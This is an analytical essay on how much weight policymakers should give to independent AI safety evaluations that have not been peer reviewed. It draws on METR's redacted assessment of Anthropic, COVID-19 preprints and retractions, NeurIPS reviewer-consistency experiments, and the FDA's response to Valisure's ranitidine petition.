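# How much weight non-peer-reviewed independent AI safety evaluations should carry in policy

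## What counts as an independent evaluation, and how it reaches policymakers

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. It is independent when the people who run it do not work for the company that developed the system. Governments rely on such tests because developers keep most technical details private, and there are few other ways to learn about their systems. Developers also test their own systems and often publish the results, but they have an obvious stake in the outcome.

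Most independent evaluations have not gone through peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They reach the public as preprints (papers researchers post before or without review), blog posts, or reports from security firms and non-profits. Officials often have to decide how to respond to an evaluation before anyone else has checked it.

### Kinds of evaluation

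Preprints are the closest of these to ordinary academic work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, grades AI companies' published plans for managing severe risks. One company scored 25% on whether third parties replicate its evaluations. It had promised only to "work with" outside testers where it judged this necessary, and had not explicitly committed to replication. Anyone can read the company's plan and dispute the grade.

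Hobbyists' reports are much less formal. They usually come from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Anyone with an account can attempt it. A typical report is a post with screenshots showing a wording that got a chatbot to give instructions it normally refuses to give. The work costs little, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats.

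Security firms do similar work commercially, and one of them tested Utah's prescribing chatbot. Their methods come from penetration testing, where the tester plays the attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who search creatively for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together, whereas a checklist would only confirm that the documented safeguards exist. A firm that publishes its findings often sells the testing that produced them, so it has a reason to lead with the most striking ones.

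A non-profit with access to a company's internal records can study what outside users cannot. METR, which evaluates the most capable AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

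Governments also run tests through bodies commonly called AI safety institutes. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In 2025 Singapore and the UK led the network's joint test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Kenya's researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. Taking part in a joint test therefore does not imply that a government can repeat it.

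What an institute does in such a test varies a good deal. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute described four techniques from its first year:

- automated question sets, which a second AI model grades against experts' marking guides;
- agent tasks, such as finding a hidden file in a target computer;
- red-teaming by specialists in a field such as chemistry or computer security;
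- uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had, such as internet search. The institute chooses tasks that are not harmful in themselves but still shed light on the risk of misuse.

The automated tests are quick and cover a lot of ground, but they do not resemble real use, and the institute warned against basing strong claims on them alone. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, told the UK Parliament in a written answer, *USA: Anthropic* (2026), that AISI continues to test the world's most capable models before their deployment.

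Any of these groups may also conduct an audit, which checks a system or company against stated criteria and ends in a documented judgement. The result depends heavily on who picks the criteria. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

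### Four separate properties

A finding can be peer-reviewed, independent, transparent or replicated without being any of the others. People tend to use "peer-reviewed" and "independent" loosely to mean "trustworthy".

A paper is peer-reviewed when other researchers have read it and an editor has accepted it, usually without anyone rerunning the experiment. A company's scientists can publish a peer-reviewed paper about their own product, using data that outsiders never see.

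An independent evaluation must at least be done by people who are not on the developer's payroll, but they may still be dependent in other ways. Adan and colleagues also require that evaluators be able to choose their methods and report their findings without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat the tests, and be able to keep going over time. An evaluator may meet only some of these conditions. It may lack computing power, for example, or have a contract that restricts what it can say. Many assessors are small organisations, which leaves them open to financial dependence on the companies they assess, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press.

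METR did two pieces of work for Anthropic, published about two weeks apart, under different terms. For the first, a short review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about this review but less so about the practice, since a vetoed review would leave no public trace. For the other, the November assessment of research speed, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what it removed.

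Transparency is how much of an evaluation other people can see. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators share at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest. A hobbyist's post can do fairly well by this measure because anyone can read the prompt and the answer, but it can also do badly if the author leaves out the model version or failed attempts.

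Replication means that other people have run the test again and seen the same result. Transparency makes this easier, but plenty of fully documented tests have never been rerun. Secret tests can also be replicated, for example if two government institutes repeat each other's test and agree without the public knowing. A successful replication shows that a result is stable, but not that the first team interpreted it correctly. Checking the interpretation requires a reanalysis, in which someone examines the existing result or setup to see whether another explanation fits better.

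People outside Anthropic carried out METR's November assessment, but no journal reviewed it, readers cannot see most of the key evidence, and nobody without similar access could repeat it. Anthropic does not dispute this. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee in writing that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

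### Why so little of this evidence goes through journals

Speed is the most obvious reason to publish evaluations without peer review. Developers replace or update their models within months, and sometimes change a model already on sale without renaming it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions the evaluators examined, and that a new version needs a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Journal review commonly takes months, whereas the AI Security Institute planned its lightest tests to take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and its deepest ones several weeks. A test meant to inform a release has to finish before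 the release, and developers do not always allow much time. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints of "razor-thin" deadlines.

Access is a second obstacle. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that any customer has, and the few with more worked under confidential contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw. Several of these authors work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from wider access, but their description is not controversial. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The company said it will not simply publish the underlying material because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Deeper access therefore tends to produce better-informed conclusions, but they rest on evidence that a journal's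 reviewers and readers could not examine.

Some material is unsafe to publish regardless of who owns it. A test of whether a model can help with a chemical weapon may contain correct answers about chemical weapons, and a full account of how a tester got past a model's safeguards also shows others how to do it. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they have seen the questions before. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests holding back a large share of any test set for this reason.

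Evaluators' incentives probably help explain the lack of peer review. A non-profit or security firm writes for companies, officials and the press, and gains little from a journal's approval a year later. The field is also young, so reviewers would have few settled standards to apply. AISI judged the science too immature for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

These reasons apply better to some cases than others. A preprint that grades published company documents uses no secret data and has no release date to meet, so little prevents its authors from submitting it to a journal. Officials can also ask whether they have done so.

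### How findings reach officials, and what officials decide

An institute inside government can brief ministers directly. Everyone else has to get officials' attention by publishing, writing to a regulator, or giving evidence to legislators. In September 2026 the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies and AISI to a session on AI security (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). One of its proposed questions was whether safety testing before release should be mandatory.

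The same committee later took up METR's assessment. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 to ask for the full, unredacted report. White declined on 4 December. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that the company had commercial reasons not to publish the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne did not have to establish that METR was right before making these requests, and if METR's estimate turns out to be wrong, the committee will have lost some staff time.

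Other decisions cost more and are harder to take back. The table runs roughly from the cheapest to the most lasting.

| Decision | What it costs if the finding is wrong | How easily officials can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a company questions | Staff time on both sides | There is little to reverse |
| Opening an investigation | Months of official work, and legal bills and bad publicity for the company | They can close the case, though suspicion may linger |
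| Warning the public | Lost sales, and users who give up a product that was helping them | A correction seldom reaches everyone who heard the warning |
| Pausing a purchase | Delay for the agency and lost income for the seller | They can resume it, if the offer still stands |
| Suing | Legal costs, possibly for years | They can settle or withdraw, but the money is gone |
| Writing a rule | Compliance costs for a whole industry, including firms whose products nobody tested | They need a new rule or a new law |
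| Banning a product | Users lose it, and the company may not survive | They can lift the ban, but customers and investors may not return |

The order is not fixed. A public warning could put a small firm out of business when a lawsuit would not have, and a temporary ban may do less damage than a badly drafted rule. Delay also leaves people exposed to any harm the product causes in the meantime. But the less drastic decisions can also produce better evidence. For example, an investigator with legal powers may obtain logs that a hobbyist never had.

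Rules outlast the models that prompted them. Kalkar and colleagues report, for example, that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits will cover models that did not exist when legislators voted. A finding about one version of one chatbot can support such a rule only if there is reason to think later systems will share the problem.

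### What "weight" means

The weight of a finding is how much it should change a decision-maker's beliefs, and therefore which decisions it can justify. A finding deserves less weight the more easily a careless test, a lucky run or a motivated author could have produced the same result even if the claim were false.

How much weight an evaluation deserves depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose a hobbyist posts a genuine exchange in which a chatbot explains how to pick a lock. The exchange is nearly conclusive evidence that the chatbot can give such an answer, but it is almost no evidence of how often this happens, or of whether the answer helped anyone who could have found a video instead. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly, which might be expected to score anywhere from 74% to 89% on a fresh set of similar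 questions. If a rival scores 87, an agency has good grounds for thinking that both models can do most of the tasks, but very weak grounds for buying the rival instead.

Relevance to the decision matters for the same reason. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to establish relevance first, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. A rigorous test may carry no weight with the official making the decision if it covers the wrong product, or the right product in a setting where no one will use it.

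How much weight METR's estimate deserves depends on the exact claim it is used to support. The central figure was a doubling of pace, but Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. All of these figures are above 1, so the assessment supports "faster than before" much better than "twice as fast". The weaker claim is enough for a committee chair who wants to see the full report, but a legislator drafting a speed limit on AI research, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, would need to know whether the true figure is closer to 1.1 or 2.9.

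## What peer review catches and misses

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best test so far of how much a lack of peer review matters. Officials had to act within days on both reviewed and unreviewed research, and later trials showed which findings were right.

### Three findings from the pandemic

In March 2020 the University of Oxford set up the RECOVERY trial to test possible COVID-19 treatments in British hospitals. One was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that the investigators randomly assigned 2,104 patients to 6 mg of the drug a day and 4,321 to usual care alone. According to the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020), they stopped recruiting for this comparison on 8 June, when the steering committee judged that they had enough patients to tell whether the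 drug helped. On 16 June they announced that it had cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. Patients who needed neither did not benefit.

The RECOVERY trial's dexamethasone results were announced before there was any paper, reviewed or not. Mahase's BMJ news report, *Covid-19*, said that all NHS hospitals would be told within 24 hours how to act on them. The figures changed little in the later journal article. According to the NHS's *UK-led clinical trial RECOVERY shows steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths among patients*, the death rates first announced were 0.65 times the usual-care rate for ventilated patients and 0.80 times for those on oxygen alone. The journal article put them at 0.64 and 0.82, according to *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*. Several smaller steroid trials also found a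 benefit, although its size varied.

The trial had weaknesses that a reviewer would probably have raised. It had no placebo, for instance, so doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. But that knowledge can distort a doctor's impression of a patient's recovery much more easily than it can distort a count of deaths.

Less than a month earlier, a peer-reviewed paper had misled officials about another drug. On 22 May, The Lancet published a study of 96,000 hospital patients, some of whom had taken the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine or the related chloroquine. It reported that those who took either drug had a higher risk of death and of heart rhythm problems, according to The Rheumatologist. The patients' own doctors, not the researchers, had chosen the treatments. The records supposedly came from more than 600 hospitals. Surgisphere, a private company, had collected them, and its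 founder, Sapan Desai, co-wrote the paper, according to Michigan Public's *Authors Retract Hydroxychloroquine Study, Citing Concern Over Data* (2020).

The next day, the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to pause the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international Solidarity trial, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial*. MORU, a research unit involved in a separate trial, recalls that the UK medicines regulator stopped that trial from enrolling patients and that regulators in France and several other countries also asked for pauses.

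Other scientists soon questioned the database. Desai's three co-authors arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset. On 4 June the three retracted the paper, saying they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". The Scientist reports that an earlier paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, which also used Surgisphere's data, has been retracted too. The data had therefore passed peer review at two of the world's leading medical journals. Stephen Evans, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told New Atlas that the data could have been checked without breaching patients' privacy. Hospitals, for example, should have been able to confirm that they had supplied records, and for roughly how many patients.

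Hydroxychloroquine turned out not to work. Aronson (2020), in *When I Use a Word . . . Retraction*, gives the result from RECOVERY, which the investigators also announced before any journal had reviewed it: 25.7% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, against 23.5% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The WHO had resumed its trial by then, and it dropped the drug on 17 June, according to Offord, in *WHO Halts Hydroxychloroquine Testing Over Safety Concerns*. So the Lancet paper delayed recruitment by less than two weeks in the WHO's test of a drug that did not help. But officials reading the paper could not know whether the drug worked, and if it had, people might have died because of the same delay.

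The third finding came from a preprint with the kind of serious flaws that critics of preprints expect. In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a trial reporting far fewer deaths among COVID-19 patients who took ivermectin, a drug for parasites. The reported effect was so large that it strongly influenced meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, and peer-reviewed journals published some of these meta-analyses. In July 2021, Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, examined the trial's data. He found patient records that appeared to be copies of others, and patients who had apparently died before the trial began. The preprint server withdrew the paper that month.

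Lawrence and other researchers went on to argue that meta-analysts take a serious risk when they work only from published summaries, a point also discussed in *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*. The problem affected more than one trial. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) examined four randomised trials of ivermectin as a preventive. They rated one as potentially fraudulent and two as having a high risk of bias, and found no significant effect on infections. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, which pools 40 trials, likewise reports no significant effect on deaths. Meanwhile, according to *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, some people had been hospitalised after taking concentrated ivermectin made for horses.

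Knowing which of these findings had been peer reviewed would have done little to help an official sort them at the time. Asking who held the patient records and whether anyone else could check them would have helped more. RECOVERY's investigators had randomised thousands of patients in NHS hospitals, which knew whether they were taking part. Surgisphere did not name its hospitals, and for eight months hardly anyone seems to have looked closely at Elgazzar's data.

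### What reviewers can see

Reviewers usually work from the manuscript alone and seldom receive the raw data. They can judge whether the design suits the question, whether the authors have overlooked earlier work, and whether the conclusions go further than the results.

Reviewers also miss many errors in the papers they read. The BMJ inserted nine major errors into each of three papers describing randomised trials and sent them to its reviewers. The 607 who took part found an average of 2.6 errors per paper, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the highest average for any one paper was about three. Errors also get past review into published papers. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) note in *The present and future of peer review* that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported.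 Many such errors can be found with only a calculator.

Fabrication is harder to see because a competent fraudster writes a plausible paper. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), the anaesthetist John Carlisle reports checking 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had each patient's records, but in only 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may reflect which authors the journal asked for records, but some false data probably also went undetected in the trials without them.

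A result can also be wrong when nobody has cheated. If a team runs an honest test and gets a misleading result by chance, its paper will describe a sound method and report the result accurately. A reviewer will find nothing to object to, and only a replication would reveal the problem.

These limits largely apply to AI evaluations too. Suppose a team reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 30 of 100 conversations. A reviewer can notice that all 100 began with the same prompt, or that the team never asked whether the advice would have worked. Without the team's logs, the reviewer cannot tell whether it ran 300 conversations and kept the worst 100. The reviewer also cannot tell whether the current version of the chatbot would do the same. Some researchers have proposed reproducibility rules for safety claims, which would address these problems more directly than another round of review.

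### How much papers change on the way to a journal

If reviewers routinely corrected serious mistakes, published papers should reach different conclusions from their preprints. Several teams have compared the two. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, had four people compare abstracts and mark every change of meaning. Oikonomidi and colleagues, in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, looked at studies that existed in more than one version. Two later teams looked only at randomised trials: Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, and Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*.

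| Study | What the team compared | How often a conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 biomedical preprints and their journal versions, most from early 2020 | 17.2% of COVID-19 abstracts, 7.2% of others |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 studies of COVID-19 interventions | 24% |
| Bai and colleagues | 119 COVID-19 trials | 2 trials (1.7%) |
| Davidson and colleagues | 109 COVID-19 drug trials | None |

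Most of the changes behind the first two figures were modest. Brierley and colleagues counted any distinct change to a main conclusion, but the journal version contradicted the preprint in only one of their 184 pairs. Oikonomidi and colleagues also counted changes between successive versions of a preprint, some of which the authors may have made without prompting from a journal. Trials probably changed least because their authors have less freedom to make changes. Researchers had registered their plans for most of the trials in Davidson and colleagues' sample before starting them.

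The two trial results that changed in Bai and colleagues' sample changed in opposite directions. In one trial, the authors had reported that a treatment worked, then withdrew the preprint because of errors in their analysis and published a negative result. In the other, a negative result became positive after the authors switched statistical methods. The first change was clearly an improvement, but it is less obvious that the second was.

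These comparisons leave out preprints that never reached a journal, some presumably because reviewers rejected them. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* found that only 22.0% of COVID-19 preprints appeared in a journal within a year, although 78% of the trial preprints in Bai and colleagues' sample had done so by October 2022. More basically, the studies measure whether a paper changed, not whether it was right. A paper based on invented records could pass review unchanged and would then count as evidence that preprints are reliable.

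Still, the journal version of a COVID-19 trial nearly always reached the same conclusion as the preprint. An official who held off acting until the journal version appeared would have waited a median of 121 days in Davidson and colleagues' sample and 186 days in Bai and colleagues'. If an AI evaluation took that long to publish, the developer could easily have replaced the model by then.

Applying the reassuring numbers directly to AI would be a mistake. Clinical trials have registered plans, ethics boards and agreed ways of reporting results, all of which constrain a paper before any reviewer sees it. A red-teaming report typically has none of these, so review might change it more.

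### When two committees judge the same papers

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers review thousands of papers over a few months. Organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, have twice measured how much a paper's outcome depends on which reviewers it gets.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the selection of papers for a conference, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

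The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They copied 10% of submissions at random and gave the copies to different reviewers, who did not know that another copy existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analyse the 882 papers that were still under review when the first reviews went out:

- The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.
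- Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Random selection would have given about 77%.
- A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other.
- The committees agreed least about the best papers. They picked 29 and 25 for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists.

The committees' decisions were more consistent than a lottery, although people often cite the 50% figure as proof that peer review is one. An accepted paper was more than three times as likely as a rejected one to be accepted by a second committee. The experiment is also weaker evidence about error than it may seem, because a committee has to decide whether a paper is new and interesting enough for one of a limited number of places. Two sensible committees can differ on that while agreeing that every number in the paper is correct. When the chairs asked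 the senior reviewers of the disputed papers why the decisions differed, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline.

To estimate how much reviewers' personal opinions affect scores, Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of the quality that all reviewers perceive in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After adjusting for leniency, personal opinion accounts for about half of the variation in scores (1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27)).

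In some of the disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Only four of the 203 cases in 2021 involved a flaw so serious that the conference rejected a paper one committee had recommended. But in an ordinary year only one committee would have reviewed each of those papers, and it would have been a matter of luck whether that committee noticed the flaw.

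Agreement between two committees doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because both can miss the same error. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of a conference that accepted papers according to how many references they contained, which would make its decisions perfectly consistent but worthless. Reviewers might also agree to accept a paper with a fabricated dataset, since the data would look equally convincing to all of them.

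For a policymaker, acceptance at a leading AI conference is modest evidence in a paper's favour, and rejection is weak evidence against it. An official who dismisses a safety paper because NeurIPS rejected it is largely deferring to the tastes of a few reviewers.

### AI conference review in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, when the first experiment was run, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that its decisions had become noisier. That is encouraging, but the finding dates from before reviewers could use chatbots to write their reviews.

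By late 2025 many reviewers were using AI to write their reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews for its 2026 meeting, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, ran its software on the reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that AI wrote 15,899 of them (21%) entirely and played some part in more than half. Pangram benefits from a high number, but when it tested the software on ICLR reviews from 2022, the software did not label any human-written review as fully AI-generated, so the 21% figure is probably about right.

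It is harder to say how AI use affects the quality of review. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgement along with the writing. That may be so, but hurried reviewers can be generous too: Cortes and Lawrence noticed that reviews submitted after the deadline in 2014 were shorter and had higher scores. Emi also accepts that AI feedback can catch mistakes that authors have missed, so a model could conceivably check a paper better than a tired volunteer would. But anyone relying on the result cannot tell which kind of check a paper received.

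Conferences have responded with rules and penalties. ICLR said it would reject papers that made extensive undisclosed use of AI, which it linked to false claims and invented references. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set up two policies for its 2026 reviewers, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited use. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers are assigned between the two partly at random, which will let the organisers compare outcomes and may eventually show whether AI assistance makes reviewers more lenient.

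ICML also held authors responsible for their reviewing. Authors had to nominate someone for each submission to review other people's work, and 398 of these reviewers broke the AI rules they had agreed to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions. This may well be a sensible deterrent, but those papers were rejected for reasons unrelated to their content.

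### The case for peer review

Review does filter out weak work, even if it changes little in the papers that get published. In Bai and colleagues' sample, preprints of trials with a low risk of bias were about three times as likely to be published at any given time as those with a high risk, after adjusting for trial size. Some researchers may never have submitted their poor trials, so review may not explain the whole difference. But the NeurIPS evidence points the same way. Among papers that the 2014 conference rejected, those with lower scores later attracted somewhat fewer citations, whereas scores did not predict citations among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than accuracy, so this is only indirect support.

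Davidson and colleagues mention two small, biased preprints in which researchers claimed that smoking protected people from COVID-19. The press covered them widely, and in some countries nicotine purchases and smoking rose. A competent reviewer would have had a good chance of objecting to the small samples and overconfident conclusions, since both are visible in the text. Many red-teaming reports have the same faults. An official without technical staff may be unable to spot them, so knowing that two or three specialists have read a paper is some help.

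Journals can also demand underlying data, which preprint servers do not. The journal Anaesthesia could ask researchers for patients' records because the researchers wanted to be published. A journal that reviewed AI evaluations could likewise ask for complete logs, except where a developer's contract kept them confidential.

Aczel and colleagues are mostly critical of peer review, but they add that researchers develop common standards by reviewing one another's work. AI safety evaluators still have few common standards, so this is a good reason for them to send their work to reviewers, but not a good reason for officials to wait for the reviews before using it. The RECOVERY trial's paper on dexamethasone also went through peer review, but hospitals had already started using the drug.

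## An independent laboratory and the US drug regulator

Anyone can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a drug by filing a citizen petition, which sets out the requested action and the evidence for it. The evidence does not have to come from a journal. In September 2019 Valisure, a small company in New Haven, Connecticut, filed a petition about ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known by the brand name Zantac. Valisure reported that the tablets contained a probable carcinogen at tens of thousands of times the FDA's limit. That figure was badly wrong, but less than seven months later the FDA, with good reason, asked every manufacturer to take ranitidine off the US market.

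### What Valisure claimed

Valisure runs an online pharmacy and tests every batch of the drugs it sells. Valisure (2019) wrote in the petition that it had found N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) during this routine testing. NDMA is a probable carcinogen that also occurs in small amounts in smoked meat and drinking water. The FDA's limit for NDMA in drugs was 96 nanograms (ng, billionths of a gram) a day. Valisure reported between 2.4 million and 3.3 million ng per tablet in all nine products it listed.

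The laboratory had used gas chromatography, which uses heat to vaporise a sample so that an instrument can separate its components. Valisure's test heated the tablets to 130 °C for 15 minutes. Ranitidine contains both of the chemical groups that combine to form NDMA, and it produces a great deal of NDMA at that temperature, so most of the NDMA Valisure measured had formed during the test. The mistake was understandable, because the FDA itself had published the method for testing a family of blood pressure drugs.

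Valisure suspected that the heat was contributing. It repeated the test at 37 °C, body temperature, and detected no NDMA, but this version could not reliably detect less than 100 ng, so it might have missed a tablet slightly over the limit. Valisure then put tablets in artificial stomach fluid with sodium nitrite, a salt found in processed meat. It again detected no NDMA at the lowest nitrite concentration, but measured 304,500 ng at the highest. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on All Pending Daubert Motions and Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion*, an expert witness in the later lawsuits said that swallowing the amount of sodium nitrite used in the highest-concentration test would be close to a fatal dose.

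All of these results were in the petition, so a patient reader could have worked out that the 3 million figure was not the amount of NDMA in an ordinary tablet. But Valisure put that figure on the first page and argued that NDMA also forms in the body under realistic conditions.

Valisure had some peer-reviewed support for its claim. In 2016 two Stanford researchers reported in the journal *Carcinogenesis* that volunteers who took ranitidine excreted 47,600 ng of NDMA in their urine over 24 hours, up from 110 ng. The researchers later retracted the paper because their equipment, like Valisure's, had created NDMA during the test. The journal's reviewers had evidently missed this problem three years before Valisure had it too.

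### What the FDA found

The FDA had known about the independent tests since the summer of 2019. The petition arrived on 13 September, and on the same day the agency told the public that some ranitidine contained low levels of NDMA. It did not tell patients to stop taking the drug. Some manufacturers began recalling their products later that month, before the FDA asked them to.

Meanwhile, the FDA's chemists tested ranitidine with liquid chromatography, which does not need high temperatures. On 2 October the agency announced that the outside laboratory's procedure had generated NDMA, and that the FDA's own method showed far less. It added that its early, limited testing had still found unacceptable levels in some samples.

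The agency posted its readings on 1 November. Every sample contained some NDMA, according to FDA's *Laboratory Tests*, but the amounts were far smaller than Valisure's. The 150 mg tablets from Sanofi, which then sold Zantac in the US, contained roughly 10 to 360 ng each. Valisure's lowest figure for the same brand was about 7,000 times the top of that range. The highest reading in the FDA's table was 860 ng, about nine times the daily limit, in another company's 300 mg product.

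The 96 ng limit applies to a day's intake, so the amount allowed in each tablet depends on the dose. The FDA assumed that a patient takes up to 300 mg of ranitidine a day and divided 96 ng by that amount, which gives 0.32 parts per million. Someone taking two 150 mg tablets would reach the limit with 48 ng in each. By April 2020 the FDA had tested about 180 samples, and 46 of them, about a quarter, were above 0.32 parts per million. The agency had not chosen the samples at random, so the share of all ranitidine on sale that exceeded the limit may have been higher or lower.

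Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told the public that many of the levels were "much lower than the levels some third-party scientists first claimed" but that some were still too high, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. At this stage the agency wanted companies to recall only the products that exceeded the limit. In December it asked them to test every lot before releasing it.

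### The second petition and the withdrawal

On 2 January 2020 another private laboratory, Emery Pharma in California, petitioned the FDA with evidence that the amount of NDMA in a tablet might change after the tablet left the factory. If so, testing each lot would not be enough.

Emery had stored ranitidine for up to two weeks and measured the NDMA at intervals. In the pure ingredient, NDMA did not change significantly at 25 °C, but at 70 °C it rose from 18 ng to 142 ng per 150 mg dose in 12 days. Emery also stored four finished products at 70 °C and reported results only for the one that accumulated the most NDMA, a mint-flavoured Zantac that went from 19 ng to 70 ng. This was fairly weak evidence, because few warehouses reach 70 °C and even the worst of the four products stayed under 96 ng per tablet. But the readings were of the same order as the FDA's, and Emery claimed only that ranitidine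 might not be stable in heat and that NDMA might also build up, more slowly, at lower temperatures.

The FDA ran its own stability tests, including accelerated tests at 40 °C and 75% humidity. After two weeks in those conditions, all the products it tested had elevated levels of NDMA. The agency also found that the level in a single batch rose over five months at room temperature, and that tablets closer to their expiry date tended to contain more. Some products changed much less than others, but the agency no longer trusted any of them to stay within the limit in people's homes until they expired, even if they had passed testing at the factory.

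On 1 April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine, including products that nobody had shown to be contaminated. The agency had no legal power to order a recall in this case, but every company complied. It answered Emery's petition the same day and granted four of the eight requests. It said it had reviewed Emery's preliminary study and would look for the final version after peer review, but it evidently saw no need to wait for that version before acting.

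### A wrong number and a useful warning

Valisure was right that ranitidine is unstable and that tablets on sale contained NDMA, but it overstated the amount by a factor of thousands. It was probably also wrong that the drug turns into NDMA inside patients. A clinical trial that FDA scientists completed in 2021 found no evidence of this, even when participants ate a diet rich in nitrite-type salts.

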